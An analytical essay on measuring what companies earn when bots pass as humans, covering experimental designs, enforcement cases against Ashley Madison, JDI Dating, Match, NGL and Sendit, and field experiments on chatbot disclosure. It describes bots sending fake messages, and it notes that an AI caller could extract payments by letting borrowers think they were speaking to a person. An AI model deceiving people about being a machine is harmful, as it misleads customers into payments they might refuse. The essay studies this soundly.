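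| | Said to be human | Said to be a machine |
|---|---|---|
| A human speaks | $6.00 | $4.50 |
| A machine speaks | $5.00 | $3.00 |

In these invented figures, the machine earns $2.00 less when customers hear that it is a machine. A human earns $1.50 less when customers hear that he is a machine, so most of the $2.00 fall comes from what people expect of machines and would happen whoever was typing. The other $0.50 appears only when a machine is typing, perhaps because customers who know start to notice its lapses. The left-hand column shows that the human's and the machine's earnings also differ by $1.00 when customers think both are human, because of a difference in selling.

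Real differences in style probably matter too. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that the displayed source and the writing style jointly shaped people's opinion of the advice, though its participants only read short texts and reported what they intended to do. The drawback of the full design is that two of its four cells require a lie, and companies have little reason to present a human as a machine, as one of those cells requires.

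To find the deceived share, the researcher has to ask people what they believe, and asking can distort the results. "Do you think you are talking to a person?" strongly hints that the answer may be no. Asking after the sale avoids the hint, but by then the purchase may have influenced the answer. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) warns of this in research on art, where people's ratings of a picture and their guesses about who made it tend to be linked whichever question comes first. It is safer to stop a random subsample of customers just before the offer, ask them, and exclude their spending from the calculation. The question should also allow the answer "I hadn't thought about it".

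Researchers can also correct for customers who don't read the notice by asking some customers in both groups whether they think the bot is human. Suppose 90% of bot A's customers think it is human without the notice, but 45% think so with it, because half of them skipped it. The difference in spending will be about $0.45. Dividing that by the 45-point fall in belief (0.45) gives the correct figure of $1 per corrected belief.

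Economists routinely use this kind of ratio, and Balla-Elliott (2023), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, showed how it can mislead. In these experiments, researchers randomly assign the information people see, which changes their beliefs and, in turn, what they do. The ratio gives the most weight to people whose beliefs change most. But people to whom a belief matters a lot have good reason to check it beforehand, so their beliefs change least when they see new information. When Balla-Elliott re-analysed six published studies with a method that weights everyone equally, the average effect of beliefs on behaviour was larger in five of them, and more than twice as large in two.

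The deceived share, p, and the stakes, s, are probably linked. A man about to spend thousands on a matchmaking service is likely to telephone first, which takes him out of the deceived group. A bot convincing enough to fool even him would raise both p and s, so multiplying the $10 measured for bot B by bot A's 90% would not predict what a better version of B would earn.

### Does dislike of machines count?

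Some customers who learn the truth leave only because they don't want to deal with a machine. Their departure raises the disclosure effect, and people disagree about whether it should.

One view is that a payment should clearly count toward a measure of deception if the customer wanted a human, the company let him think he had one, and he paid. Consumer law takes his preference as given, as it would if he had asked for a blue car and got a green one that drove equally well. The company's conduct supports this view, since a company that thought its customers didn't mind a bot would have no reason to hide it.

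The opposing view is that the customer got the membership he paid for, on accurate terms, and suffered no identifiable loss. On this view, a large disclosure effect may reflect prejudice against bots, and a company with a competent, honest bot would score as a serious deceiver only because its customers are biased. Mann's test keeps the employer uninformed for this reason.

Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate preferences from mistakes. Some customers would leave on learning that the agent is software because they prefer human company or want their money to pay a human's wages. Those lost sales belong in a measure of materiality. Sales lost because customers wrongly think the software will misquote the price should be excluded, since they result from a new mistake. To help separate the two, a third group of customers could be told that the agent is software and shown its true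 error rate beside that of the human staff. If half of the lost sales come back, that half was probably due to a mistake about competence. The rest may be due to preference or to disbelief in the company's figures.

The second view is stronger when the aim is to measure harm. The $2.00 in the bot B example is a change in spending, and the customers got something for it. How much worse off they are depends on what they would have done with the money instead.

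### The price cut that restores sales

Dollars per customer are hard to compare between a $5 app and a $5,000 course. Another measure is how far the company would have to cut its price to keep selling as much once customers knew the truth.

Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 customers buy a $20 subscription when the company hides the bot's identity, and 90 do when the company states it. The company then tries lower prices on further groups of informed customers and finds that 100 in 1,000 buy at $19. Hiding the bot's identity therefore raised sales as much as a $1 (5%) discount.

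Companies that already know how their customers respond to prices can use a shortcut. *The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026) defines the "equivalent price change" as the effect of an intervention on demand divided by the price elasticity, and calculates it for nudges such as reminders and comparisons with the neighbours. The elasticity is the percentage by which demand changes when the price changes by 1%. Electricity nudges cut household use by 4.75% on average, and the elasticity was 0.45, so the equivalent price change was about 11%. In the subscription example, if the elasticity is 2, a 10% fall in sales divided by 2 gives the same 5%.

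The measure needs careful interpretation when customers hardly respond to price, because even a modest disclosure effect could then be equivalent to a large price change. For example, nudges raised flu vaccination by about 35%, which at a price elasticity of 0.33 was equivalent to making the vaccine free.

A more serious problem is that the price cut restores the number of sales but not necessarily the same customers. One customer may value the subscription $15 less after learning the truth and another $1 less, yet each counts as one lost sale, and buyers attracted by the lower price can replace them both. Allcott and Taubinsky compared this kind of measure with a direct estimate of how much ignorance distorted what people would pay for lightbulbs. At market prices, the measure was only about half the direct estimate.

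### Choice after debriefing

Their direct estimate came from asking the same people to choose twice. Participants chose between energy-saving and ordinary bulbs at a range of prices. A randomly chosen group then learned about running costs, and everyone chose again. The information raised what people would pay for the energy-saving bulb by an average of $2.30, which is large compared with the extra $2.90 they would pay for it at the start. With both sets of choices from each person, the researchers could see how the change varied between people who had been keen on the bulb and people who hadn't.

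In the equivalent for a chatbot, the company tells each customer after he buys that the agent was software and offers him his money back. If he keeps the membership, that is fairly good evidence that he didn't need to believe the agent was human to want it. A comparison of group averages can't show this about any one person.

Some buyers would take a refund even if they never learned the truth, so a second group must get the same refund offer without being told it. If 14 in 100 buyers return the product after hearing the truth and 4 in 100 return it without hearing the truth, about 10 purchases in 100 depended on the false belief.

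Refunds can understate or overstate how many purchases the truth would have prevented. People tend to keep what they already have, and even a simple refund form deters some of them, so the experiment may miss some of these purchases. It may also count too many, because a buyer who wouldn't have minded a bot may still want his money back out of anger at being fooled. His refund measures his reaction to the deception rather than what he would have done if he had known. The method also covers only buyers, and it suits goods better than conversations, which can't be returned.

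### What false advertising has earned

Economists have already measured how people respond to other people's claims, some of them false. In *Do “Made in USA” Claims Matter?*, Kong and Rao ran more than 900 eBay auctions of screen protectors for phones and watches, and varied only whether the listing included the words "Made in USA". The average selling price was 26 cents, and the claim added 7 cents, a premium of 28%, according to Chicago Booth's *The ‘Made-in-USA’ Label Boosts Prices, but Just a Little*. Winning bids don't include shoppers who lost or never bid. When Kong and Rao allowed for those shoppers, they found that a few didn't want an American product at all and that the rest would pay 11 cents more on average.

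The screen protectors really were American, so no buyers were deceived. The auctions measured only what the belief was worth to buyers, which is s in the formula, and not the deceived share. But bidders can't tell a true claim from a false one on a listing, so a liar could presumably collect the same premium. Researchers could run a similar test for chatbots by truthfully telling some customers served by a human agent that the agent is human. If most customers already assume that, however, the result will understate what the belief is worth.

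The bidders' reasons are also relevant to the argument about disliking machines. In a follow-up survey, conservatives were more likely to bid on the labelled product and said they wanted to support American companies and workers. The FTC treats a false "Made in USA" claim as deceptive even though that motive has nothing to do with how well a screen protector works. Kong and Rao also studied four brands that had to drop the claim. Weekly sales fell by 2% for Gorilla Glue, 6% for Loctite glues and nearly 20% for Tramontina cookware, while sales of the fourth brand, Gorilla Tape, declined gradually.

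Health claims seem to have been worth much more. In *Demand for “Healthy” Products*, Rao and Wang (2015) followed the purchases of tens of thousands of American households before and after the FTC ordered the makers of four products to stop making misleading claims. The products were Kellogg's Frosted Mini-Wheats, which supposedly improved children's attentiveness by nearly 20%; two Dannon yogurt products; and Airborne, a supplement sold as a cold remedy. Each product's monthly revenue fell by 12% to 67%, a loss of $0.40 million to $3.82 million.

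Those orders were not randomly assigned, so Rao and Wang had to rule out other causes for the drop in sales. They controlled for prices, advertising and competitors. They looked at similar products that shoppers were unlikely to buy as substitutes, such as hot oatmeal for the cereal, and found no comparable drop. They also repeated the analysis around earlier dates when sales had dipped for other reasons, and found that sales fell more steeply after the orders.

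Their best evidence that the claim itself mattered is that, after the order, sales fell most among households that had never bought Mini-Wheats before the claim appeared. Kellogg's had added the attentiveness claim in January 2008 without changing the cereal. Households that already liked the cereal mostly kept buying it, as we would expect of people who would have bought it without the claim.

The falls don't measure s exactly. The orders removed a claim, but national news services also reported them, so some shoppers learned that the company had misled them and may have left in disgust, which would make the fall too large. Others never saw the news and went on believing the claim, which would make the fall too small. The same two problems would arise if a company had to admit to using bots.

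Rao and Wang estimated that the attentiveness claim brought Kellogg's about $105 million in revenue over 32 months, assuming that the claim caused the whole rise in market share. Kellogg's later agreed to pay $4 million to settle a class action.

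## Enforcement cases against companies whose software posed as people

Shoppers who believed Kellogg's claim knew that Kellogg's was making it, but since 2014 US authorities have sued several companies over messages that seemed to come from private individuals when the company's software had generated or passed them on. The cases follow a similar pattern, in which a user opens a free account, receives a message from someone who appears interested in him, and has to pay to answer it or find out who sent it.

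Most of the evidence comes from complaints, the documents an agency files to start a lawsuit. They often contain sales figures and staff emails that outside researchers could not get. But they give only the agency's allegations. Most of these companies settled, so no court has checked their figures.

### Ashley Madison

Ashley Madison is a dating site for people who want affairs, and members had to buy a "full membership" to write to anyone. The FTC alleged that staff built fake profiles, called "engagers", from the photographs and details of members who had not used their accounts for at least a year. These profiles sent winks, automated replies and stock messages to members with no credits, who would have to spend money to respond. In 2014 the site had 28,417 engager profiles, all but three of them female. The FTC alleged that customers had no way to tell these profiles' messages from those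 of real members.

The complaint alleges that "in many instances" until April 2013, members upgraded so that they could write to the fake profiles, but it doesn't give the number of memberships the engagers sold. The other figures are totals. About 1.4 million US customers paid for something on the site between 2002 and 2015, and US revenue in 2015 was an estimated $47.4 million. By the FTC's dates, the company had stopped using engagers in August 2014, so it earned the 2015 revenue without them. The complaint doesn't include revenue from 2013, which would have been a useful comparison, though hard to interpret because hackers published the names of paying customers in August 2015.

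The same complaint includes an exact count for a different alleged deception. The company charged $19 for a "Full Delete" of a member's profile but kept some personal information for up to a year. From December 2012 to December 2015, 125,714 US customers paid a total of $2,388,566 for this service. They were easy to count because every buyer bought the service that the company had misdescribed. But the figure doesn't show how many purchases the deception caused, because some customers may have wanted only to get their profile off the site before a spouse saw it, and would have paid $19 for that.

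The company settled with the FTC and a group of states in December 2016 for about $1.6 million. Only one of the FTC's five counts concerned fake profiles, and the other four concerned security and deletion, so the sum is weak evidence of how much the engagers had earned.

### The leaked Canadian sales figures

The hackers also published internal emails and source code, which the journalist Annalee Newitz examined. *Ashley Madison Used Chatbots to Lure Cheaters, Then Threatened to Expose Them* (Morris, 2016) reports that Newitz found internal documents showing that in 80% of first purchases, a man was trying to communicate with a bot.

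That figure shows whom the men wanted to write to, but not necessarily why they paid. If most messages in a new member's inbox came from bots, even a man who had always meant to buy a membership would probably use it to write to a bot.

Gizmodo's *One Chart That Shows How Much Money Ashley Madison Made Using Bots* has better evidence, from an April 2012 email thread between the parent company's chief executive and chief operating officer. The company turned off its bots in Canada in early 2011, and revenue there fell sharply. When it turned them on again 14 months later, monthly revenue rose from roughly $60,000 to $110,500. A second chart showed the same fall and recovery in conversion, the share of non-paying guests who became paying customers.

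Because the company removed the bots and then brought them back, this amounts to a natural experiment that is more convincing than a single before-and-after comparison. A new competitor might explain the fall in 2011, for example, but it would have to disappear just as the bots returned. The conversion chart also makes it less likely that revenue was simply following the number of visitors.

But there was no control group, such as a similar country where the company left the bots running throughout, so we can't rule out that something else changed in Canada at the same time. A company that wants more revenue may well turn on its bots, cut its prices and buy more advertising in the same month. The period after the bots returned was also short. If they went off in January 2011, they came back in March 2012, and the email thread is from 26 April. When the bots returned, Canada had more than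 a year's worth of free members who had never heard from one, and a burst of purchases from them might not have lasted.

Turning off the bots also left men with no message at all, which is different from telling them the truth about the bots. Any message reminds a man that he has an account, and some men would have bought a membership after an honest reminder from the company. The Canadian figures therefore combine the effect of the false belief with the effect of the reminder. I expect the false belief mattered more, since few men would pay to flirt with a machine, but the charts can't separate the two.

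At face value, the bots accounted for $50,500 of the $110,500, or about 46% of revenue, which is well below 80%. The two percentages don't have to agree, because the first is a share of total revenue in Canada and the second is a share of first purchases. Still, we would expect a gap in this direction if many men who paid to answer a bot would otherwise have paid to write to someone else.

Leaked data can also mislead readers. Newitz first estimated that about 12,000 real women were active on the site, using database columns that seemed to show when members had last checked their messages or chatted. Newitz corrected this in Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots*, explaining that the columns recorded the last time a bot had contacted each member and that the leaked database contained no record of human activity. The database did show that bots had emailed about 20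 million of the site's 31 million men and had started chats with about 11 million. It also marked 70,572 accounts as bots, of which 43 were male. That total is more than twice the FTC's count, perhaps because the FTC counted the profiles on the site in a single year.

The source code shows that the bots were crude, with opening lines such as "u busy?" and "anybody home? lol". Judges in a five-minute Turing-style test would probably have caught most of them, as they caught ELIZA. But a man had to pay before he could reply, so he had only the opening line to judge by, and a bot that would have failed the test could still sell memberships.

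The code is also evidence of intent. In one comment, a developer explained that the bots' start times were random so that they would not all appear at once. Morris reported that the parent company confirmed in 2016, after an audit by Ernst & Young, that it had used bots, and said it had stopped entirely by late 2015. He also cited a CNN Money report that when customers disputed charges, the company told them it would mail records of their activity to their homes, which would have given a married customer a strong reason to drop his complaint.

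### JDI Dating

In 2014, two years before it sued Ashley Madison, the FTC brought a similar case against JDI Dating, a company based in England. It alleged that the company sent new users messages from computer-generated profiles, which the company called "Virtual Cupids". The messages appeared to come from people nearby who wanted to meet. To reply, users had to buy a membership that typically cost $10 to $30 a month and renewed automatically.

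JDI agreed to pay $616,165. The FTC had also objected to the automatic renewals, so the amount doesn't measure the effect of the fake messages alone.

### Match.com

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019), outside fraudsters opened accounts on Match.com and contacted other members. Match's software then automatically sent the recipients an advertisement with lines such as "You caught his eye" and an invitation to subscribe to see the message. People mostly wrote the original messages, and the software relayed them along with the company's assurance that the sender was interested. Recipients were therefore misled mainly about the sender's motive, although some of the senders may have been bots.

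The FTC alleged that Match had already flagged many of the senders as likely fraudsters. Match held back a flagged account's emails to paying subscribers until it had finished a fraud review, but delivered the same account's emails to non-subscribers immediately. Anyone who then subscribed found either a message from a probable scammer or a notice that the profile was "unavailable". According to the FTC, people often paid more than $100 for the subscription.

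Between June 2016 and May 2018, customers bought 499,691 Match subscriptions within 24 hours of receiving an advertisement for a fraudulent communication, according to the company's own analysis. When the FTC announced its lawsuit, it alleged that Match had used such advertisements to trick "hundreds of thousands of consumers" into subscribing.

The count of 499,691 doesn't establish that contact from scammers caused those subscriptions. It would include anyone who already planned to subscribe when a scammer "liked" their profile, and anyone who heard from a scammer and a real user on the same day but subscribed because of the real user. It would also miss anyone who thought about a fraudulent message for three days before paying. The count could be too high or too low, though I would guess too high, because new members are probably the most likely both to attract scammers and to subscribe.

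Another figure in the FTC's complaint shows how much depends on the missing comparison. About 2.25 million non-subscribers received emails that Match would have held back from subscribers, and more than 250,000 of them, or about 11%, subscribed within 24 hours. The number of subscriptions caused by the emails depends on how many of these people would have subscribed that day anyway, which the complaint doesn't say. Here are three possibilities, using 250,000 as the total:

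| Share who would have subscribed anyway | Subscriptions caused by the emails |
|---|---|
| 1% | 227,500 |
| 5% | 137,500 |
| 10% | 25,000 |

Match could have estimated the emails' effect on subscriptions with a randomized test. It already had software that kept suspicious emails from reaching subscribers, and it could have done the same for a random half of non-subscribers, then compared subscriptions between the two halves. This would also have made half of the non-subscribers safer from scammers. The FTC alleged that Match tracked the advertisements' effect on subscriber numbers, but the method it described was the 24-hour count. The complaint mentions no internal test with a comparison group.

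Match (2019) called the allegations baseless. It said that most of the accounts the FTC called fraudulent belonged to spammers, bots and people with something to sell, rather than romance scammers, and that the fraud rate in emails had been 1% or less since 2013. A low rate can still mean many victims, because 1% of 400 million emails is 4 million, about the number of suspicious emails the FTC said Match had delivered to non-subscribers in those two years. Match didn't mention the 499,691 subscriptions in its statement.

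Match never had to defend that number at trial. In March 2022, according to the docket on PacerMonitor, Judge Ed Kinkeade dismissed both counts about fraudulent messages with prejudice, so the FTC couldn't bring them again in that court. He relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. Goldman's *Quick Links from the Past Year, Part 7 (Section 230)* quotes his reasoning that the FTC had not alleged that Match created the fraudulent accounts, and that the advertisements went out after any user's message, honest or not. Ashley Madison and JDI would have had trouble using this defence, since they had allegedly made the profiles themselves.

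Match settled the rest of the case for $14 million without admitting or denying the allegations. The settlement, set out in the FTC's *Proposed Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), covers a subscription guarantee, the cancellation process and the treatment of customers who disputed charges. It does not cover fraudulent messages, so the $14 million does not indicate how much revenue those messages brought in.

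Match's guarantee promised six free months to anyone who bought six months and didn't "meet someone special". The FTC alleged that Match failed to explain the conditions properly. Between 2013 and 2016, customers bought nearly 2.5 million subscriptions with the guarantee. Match gave out only 32,438 free extensions and billed nearly a million buyers for another six months. In the sales records, those buyers would look like satisfied customers who had decided to stay. Some may have been, but according to a 2015 internal presentation, members often thought they had cancelled when they had not.

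### NGL and Sendit

NGL and Sendit are phone apps for receiving anonymous messages, popular with teenagers. A user posts a link on a social media account with a prompt such as "ask me anything", and friends can reply without giving their names. A button under each message offers to reveal who sent it, and pressing it leads to a weekly subscription. The authorities allege that both companies also sent users messages of their own that looked as though they came from friends.

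A purchase made to find out which friend sent a message would be better evidence of deception than a dating membership is. A membership is still worth something if one admirer turns out to be fake, but nobody who knew that the company had sent the message would pay to find out which friend had sent it. Neither complaint includes a count of the users who pressed the button under a fake message and subscribed on the spot. With that count, we could reasonably attribute most of those purchases to the belief that a friend had written, though not all, since the subscriptions covered real messages too and a curious user might have paid after the next one.

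According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024), filed jointly with the Los Angeles district attorney, fewer than 1,000 people downloaded NGL in the six months after its launch in December 2021. The company then began sending computer-generated messages whenever someone posted a prompt. It had more than 1,000 of these messages, such as "I know what you did" and "I've had a crush on you for years". By July 2022 the app had millions of new users, and more of them were buying NGL Pro, which cost $9.99 a week and later $6.99. Subscribers got only hints about who had sent a message, such as the type of phone the sender had used, and some of these hints were false.

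The fake messages may have contributed to this growth, but the complaint doesn't show how much. NGL was also recruiting popular high-school students and planning to use influencers, and an app that depends on sharing links can spread quickly once enough people have it. Nobody received a fake message before downloading the app, so the messages could attract new users only by encouraging existing ones to keep posting links. One founder seemed to think the messages had this effect, writing that some people were sharing the link every day even though "all they get is fake questions".

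The same founder noticed that users in countries where English was not the main language were more likely to quit when they received fake messages. The messages were in English, so friends obviously hadn't written them. This is the complaint's only comparison between people who could easily detect the deception and people who couldn't, and it is consistent with the app keeping users partly by fooling them. But the complaint gives no numbers for the comparison, and these users might also have quit simply because the app kept sending them messages in English.

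When one founder admitted that notifying users of a "new message" was "kinda a lie", the other replied that this wording produced significantly higher engagement. The complaint doesn't say whether they properly tested different wordings, and higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean more payments.

In about August 2022, after bad reviews and press coverage, NGL added a line to the fake messages saying that they came "from team NGL". One founder wrote that people would still mistake the message for a real one they could answer. If he was right, comparing sales before and after the change would underestimate the effect of the deception, as would the same comparison for a chatbot notice that customers don't read.

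Users complained that the fake messages had tricked them into buying NGL Pro, and asked for refunds, which the company rarely gave. NGL and its founders settled in July 2024 for $5 million and agreed not to offer anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18. The case also involved children's privacy, hidden subscription terms and false claims about AI moderation, so the $5 million doesn't measure the effect of the fake messages either.

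The Sendit case is similar but larger. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), the app's maker, Iconic Hearts, picked messages from a list of more than 175 and sent them to users about 279 million times between early 2021 and late 2024. The company also sold a "Diamond Membership", usually for $8.99 or $9.99 a week, that it promised would reveal the senders. Members got hints instead, and generally had to pay another $29.99 to learn a real sender's name.

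According to the complaint, someone shared a Sendit prompt in a way that no one else could see, and messages arrived anyway, including "your smile is cute". After the user bought a Diamond Membership, the app gave the same hint for all three messages in the complaint's example, that the sender was in Long Beach and had an iPhone. This is good evidence that the company fabricated both the messages and the hints, but it can't show how often the messages led an ordinary teenager to pay.

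The government alleges that Iconic Hearts made "tens of millions of dollars" from members after falsely promising them information about senders. That total includes people who subscribed after a fake message and people who subscribed after a real one and got a useless hint. Some also thought they were making a single payment, when the membership renewed every week. The complaint doesn't divide the revenue among these three false beliefs.

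In February 2022, Apple threatened to remove Sendit from its app store after receiving many refund requests and complaints. Sendit's chief executive allegedly promised that real people would send all the messages, but the fake ones continued. The government sued in September 2025 and asked for a jury trial. Unlike NGL's case, this one did not begin with a settlement, and the government's claims remain allegations.

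### Chatbots that hold conversations

The bots in the cases so far sent messages that people had written. The best-known ruling about a more conversational system, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), came from a tribunal in British Columbia and concerns a mistake. A chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. But the airline didn't allow applications after travel, and it refused to give him the discount.

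The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. It found negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness, not intent to mislead. The wrong answer was probably an error rather than deception, since nothing suggested that it served the airline's purposes. The case also wasn't about whether the chatbot had passed for a human.

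The tribunal based the damages on the difference between the full fare and the discounted one. That amount reflects what the chatbot's error cost one customer, but it doesn't show how many other people received the same answer or bought tickets because of it. The airline also didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the case can't count as evidence about language models.

Regulators have also looked into companion chatbots, mainly because of privacy and the risks to young people. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about their companion products. This was an inquiry rather than a lawsuit, but it could eventually produce useful payment data because the FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement. Earlier that year, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the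 companion app Replika €5 million over its handling of personal data and its lack of age checks. The fine didn't depend on whether the app had deceived anyone into paying.

None of these records counts payments that people made because a language model deceived them. Such a count would be harder to produce than in the earlier cases, because a language model may say something different to every customer. Investigators could learn what Sendit's users had seen by reading its list of stock messages. With a language model, they would need the transcripts, and would have to work out which statements were false and whether the customer had relied on them.

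### Which cases reach court

The case files record real purchases, and some also include private messages that show how valuable a company's staff thought the deception was. NGL's founders discussed making the fake messages harder to detect, so they evidently believed it would hurt the business if users found out.

But agencies choose which companies to sue, and they have good reason to choose flagrant cases with many complaints. They are less likely to sue a company that raised its sales by 2% with a slightly misleading chatbot, or one whose customers never discover the truth, even if it deceives them more successfully than NGL did. These cases show that software posing as people can be part of a profitable business, but they don't show how common this is or how much a typical company would gain.

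Settlements also remove trials as a source of evidence. At trial, the companies would have had reason to challenge figures such as Match's 24-hour count, and the agencies to find better ones, although the FTC can usually prove deception without such figures.

The companies probably still have the data to estimate how many purchases the fake messages caused. According to the authorities, Ashley Madison stopped using engagers in August 2014, and Match stopped delivering suspicious emails to non-subscribers in mid-2018. NGL added its line about "team NGL" in 2022, and Sendit sent its fake messages unlabeled until about the end of 2024. Comparing daily sales before and after these dates with sales in a similar market where nothing had changed would give at least a rough estimate. None of the four complaints includes those sales figures.

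## Field experiments on machines that sell and collect debts

Unlike those cases, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu, 2019) included a randomly chosen group of customers who knew they were dealing with a machine. The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to get a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The calls were highly structured and offered to renew a loan. The six groups differed in who called (the bot, a proficient worker or an inexperienced one) and in whether and when the bot said it was a bot.

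When the bot did not disclose that it was a bot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. At that rate, the bot would make about 20 sales in the number of calls inexperienced workers needed to make 25.

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. Compared with customers who hadn't been told, they thought the bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic. In Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot* (2020), Luo compared their wariness to people's reactions to robots in films like *The Terminator*. Hanging up and not responding didn't fully explain the fall in sales, which remained after the researchers accounted for both.

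Disclosure did less damage when it came later, and when customers already had some experience with AI.

### What the 79.7% measures

All the customers got the same loan offer, so those who mistook the bot for a human didn't pay more or get less as a result. The mistake could only affect whether they accepted the offer. An effect on that decision is enough to make the mistake material in the FTC's sense, and the experiment is unusually direct evidence of materiality because the customers were making a real financial decision and weren't looking out for bots.

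If we assume that the disclosure only affected people who would otherwise have taken the bot for a human, at least four in five of the undisclosed bot's sales went to people who believed it was human and would have said no without that belief.

But that assumption is doubtful here, because the disclosure also shortened the conversation. Customers who give one-word answers and end the call early hear less about the loan, and may turn it down without really knowing what it is. The late-disclosure result fits this explanation, because those customers had heard more of the offer and had some evidence that the bot was competent before they learned the truth. It also fits another explanation, which is that people who have nearly agreed to something find it awkward to back out. The 79.7% overstates how much the false belief itself mattered if the first explanation is right, and the late-disclosure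 result understates it if the second is right.

Some sales also seem to have been lost because customers made the mistake described earlier and assumed that a disclosed bot must be less competent. Disclosure had a smaller effect on people with experience of AI, which suggests that better-informed customers made this mistake less often, but the experiment can't show how much of the 79.7% drop in sales it explains.

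It is even less clear that the deception hurt anyone. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, describe the renewal as an attractive offer. If it was, the customers who refused it after the disclosure may have been the ones who lost out. But a loan has to be repaid, and the experiment measured only one response within about a minute, so it can't show whether the people who accepted were glad of it a year later.

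### Debt collection by an obvious machine

Choi and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which there was little identity deception. A large online lender in China had used AI callers since 2018 to chase late payments, and people could easily tell from the synthetic voice that they were talking to a machine. The software recognised speech, sorted each answer into one of seven categories and replied from a script.

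The researchers had records of more than 22 million overdue debts, and two features of the lender's rules let them compare AI callers with human ones.

The first was a cut-off at 300 yuan (about $42) of outstanding principal. The lender left nearly all debts at or below this amount to AI callers permanently, while human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day at the latest. Someone who owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301, so a jump in repayments at the cut-off should be due to the type of caller.

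The second was a true experiment. Each month the lender set aside a random 10% of larger debts whose borrowers were late for the second time. Human callers handled half of these from the start. AI callers handled the other half until the fifth day, when humans took over.

The table shows how much less the lender collected when it used AI callers, in percentage points of the amount originally overdue. The researchers discounted later repayments at 24% a year.

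| Days overdue | AI permanently (small debts) | AI until day 5, then humans (larger debts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | | 12 |
| 10 | | 2 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 5 | 0.7 |

The figures in the last column are the most surprising. Human callers handled both halves of the experiment from the sixth day, yet almost a year later they still hadn't recovered everything lost in four days of AI calls. Borrowers whom AI had called first were also more likely to miss their next monthly payment. The share who missed it was 60% among those called only by humans and 2.3 percentage points higher among those AI had called.

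Choi and colleagues checked whether any weak start would cause a lasting loss in repayments. Calls on weekends and calls by inexperienced staff also brought in less money at first, but those gaps closed within days. This suggests that something about the machine put people off, though the researchers admit that the comparison is uneven, since even the weakest human callers were much better than the AI. An equally bad human caller might have done the same lasting damage.

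### How far payments move without deception

The lender's results show a large difference in payments between borrowers called by machines and those called by people, even though almost nobody was deceived about who was calling. The difference mostly reflects how well each kind of caller did the job and how people respond to a machine when they know it is one. Someone who knew only the totals and which group the machines had called might mistake the difference for a measure of deception.

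We can't say exactly how much of the gap is due to the caller being a machine and how much to its sounding like one, because the lender used only two of the four combinations in the two-by-two design described earlier, humans who sounded human and machines that sounded like machines. The human callers also made 29% more calls a day to each borrower. That seems to be a minor factor, since Choi and colleagues estimate that the longer wait between AI calls explains only 1.7 points of the roughly 9-point gap on the first day. The AI was also less flexible. Its conversations were about half a minute shorter, after adjusting for the time of day, and nearly all about the same length.

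Borrowers' promises to pay may be a better clue. Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to make one to an AI caller than to a human. Among those who did promise, the ones who had promised a human were 20 points more likely to have paid by the end of the day. The researchers suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding. If they are right, a lender with a more convincing AI voice could collect more money by letting borrowers think they had promised a person, which would be a material deception. The lender didn't try this, so its records don't show how much more it would collect.

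The borrowers reacted much less strongly than the customers in *Machines vs. Humans*. On the first day of calls in the randomised experiment, AI collected 33% less than humans, whereas disclosure cut loan sales by about 80%. One likely reason is that a customer can turn down a new loan without penalty, but a borrower who ignores a debt faces late fees and a damaged credit record. People may act on their dislike of machines mainly when doing so has little consequence for them.

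The timing of the measurement may matter too. If Choi and colleagues had stopped counting on the fifth day, they would have reported a gap of 12 points, most of which turned out to be late payment rather than lost payment. Luo's team counted answers given during one phone call, but some of the customers who turned down the disclosed bot may have renewed their loans the following week. If so, the 79.7% also partly reflects delay.

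### A bot that says "um"

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) found a much smaller effect in another voice-call experiment, run with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. A bot called 11,000 drivers to ask whether they were free to carry a particular load. With some drivers, it began by introducing itself as the company's AI customer service. With others, it used human-sounding interjections ("well", "super") or fillers ("so, um"). Some drivers heard all of these together.

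Disclosure cut the share of drivers who responded by 11.1 percentage points, from roughly 85%. But according to the full results published by Xu and colleagues, it made no detectable difference to the share who said they were willing to take the load. Apparently, the drivers put off by the bot didn't want the work anyway. This makes sense because a driver with an empty truck cares mostly about the route and the price, and the bot told anyone who asked that a person would discuss the price later.

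The "ums" mattered more than the disclosure. Compared with the plain undisclosed bot, this is how each version changed the drivers' reactions, in percentage points:

| Version of the bot | Responded | Willing to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Fillers only | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

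Disclosing that the speaker was a machine reduced the number of responses, but drivers were about as willing to take the load with disclosure as without it. If the "ums" had worked by making drivers think they were talking to a person, disclosure should have removed most of the benefit. Drivers seem instead to have found the more natural speech easier to deal with, whether or not they thought a human was speaking. A company whose sales rise after it makes its bot sound more human has therefore not necessarily deceived more people.

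I'm less sure of this than I would like, because the disclosure was weak. In the sample calls, the bot mentions AI customer service once, then says "I am the dispatcher" in its next turn. A driver on a noisy road could easily miss the mention of AI or believe the dispatcher claim instead. The outcome was also only a stated intention, and saying yes didn't commit drivers to anything.

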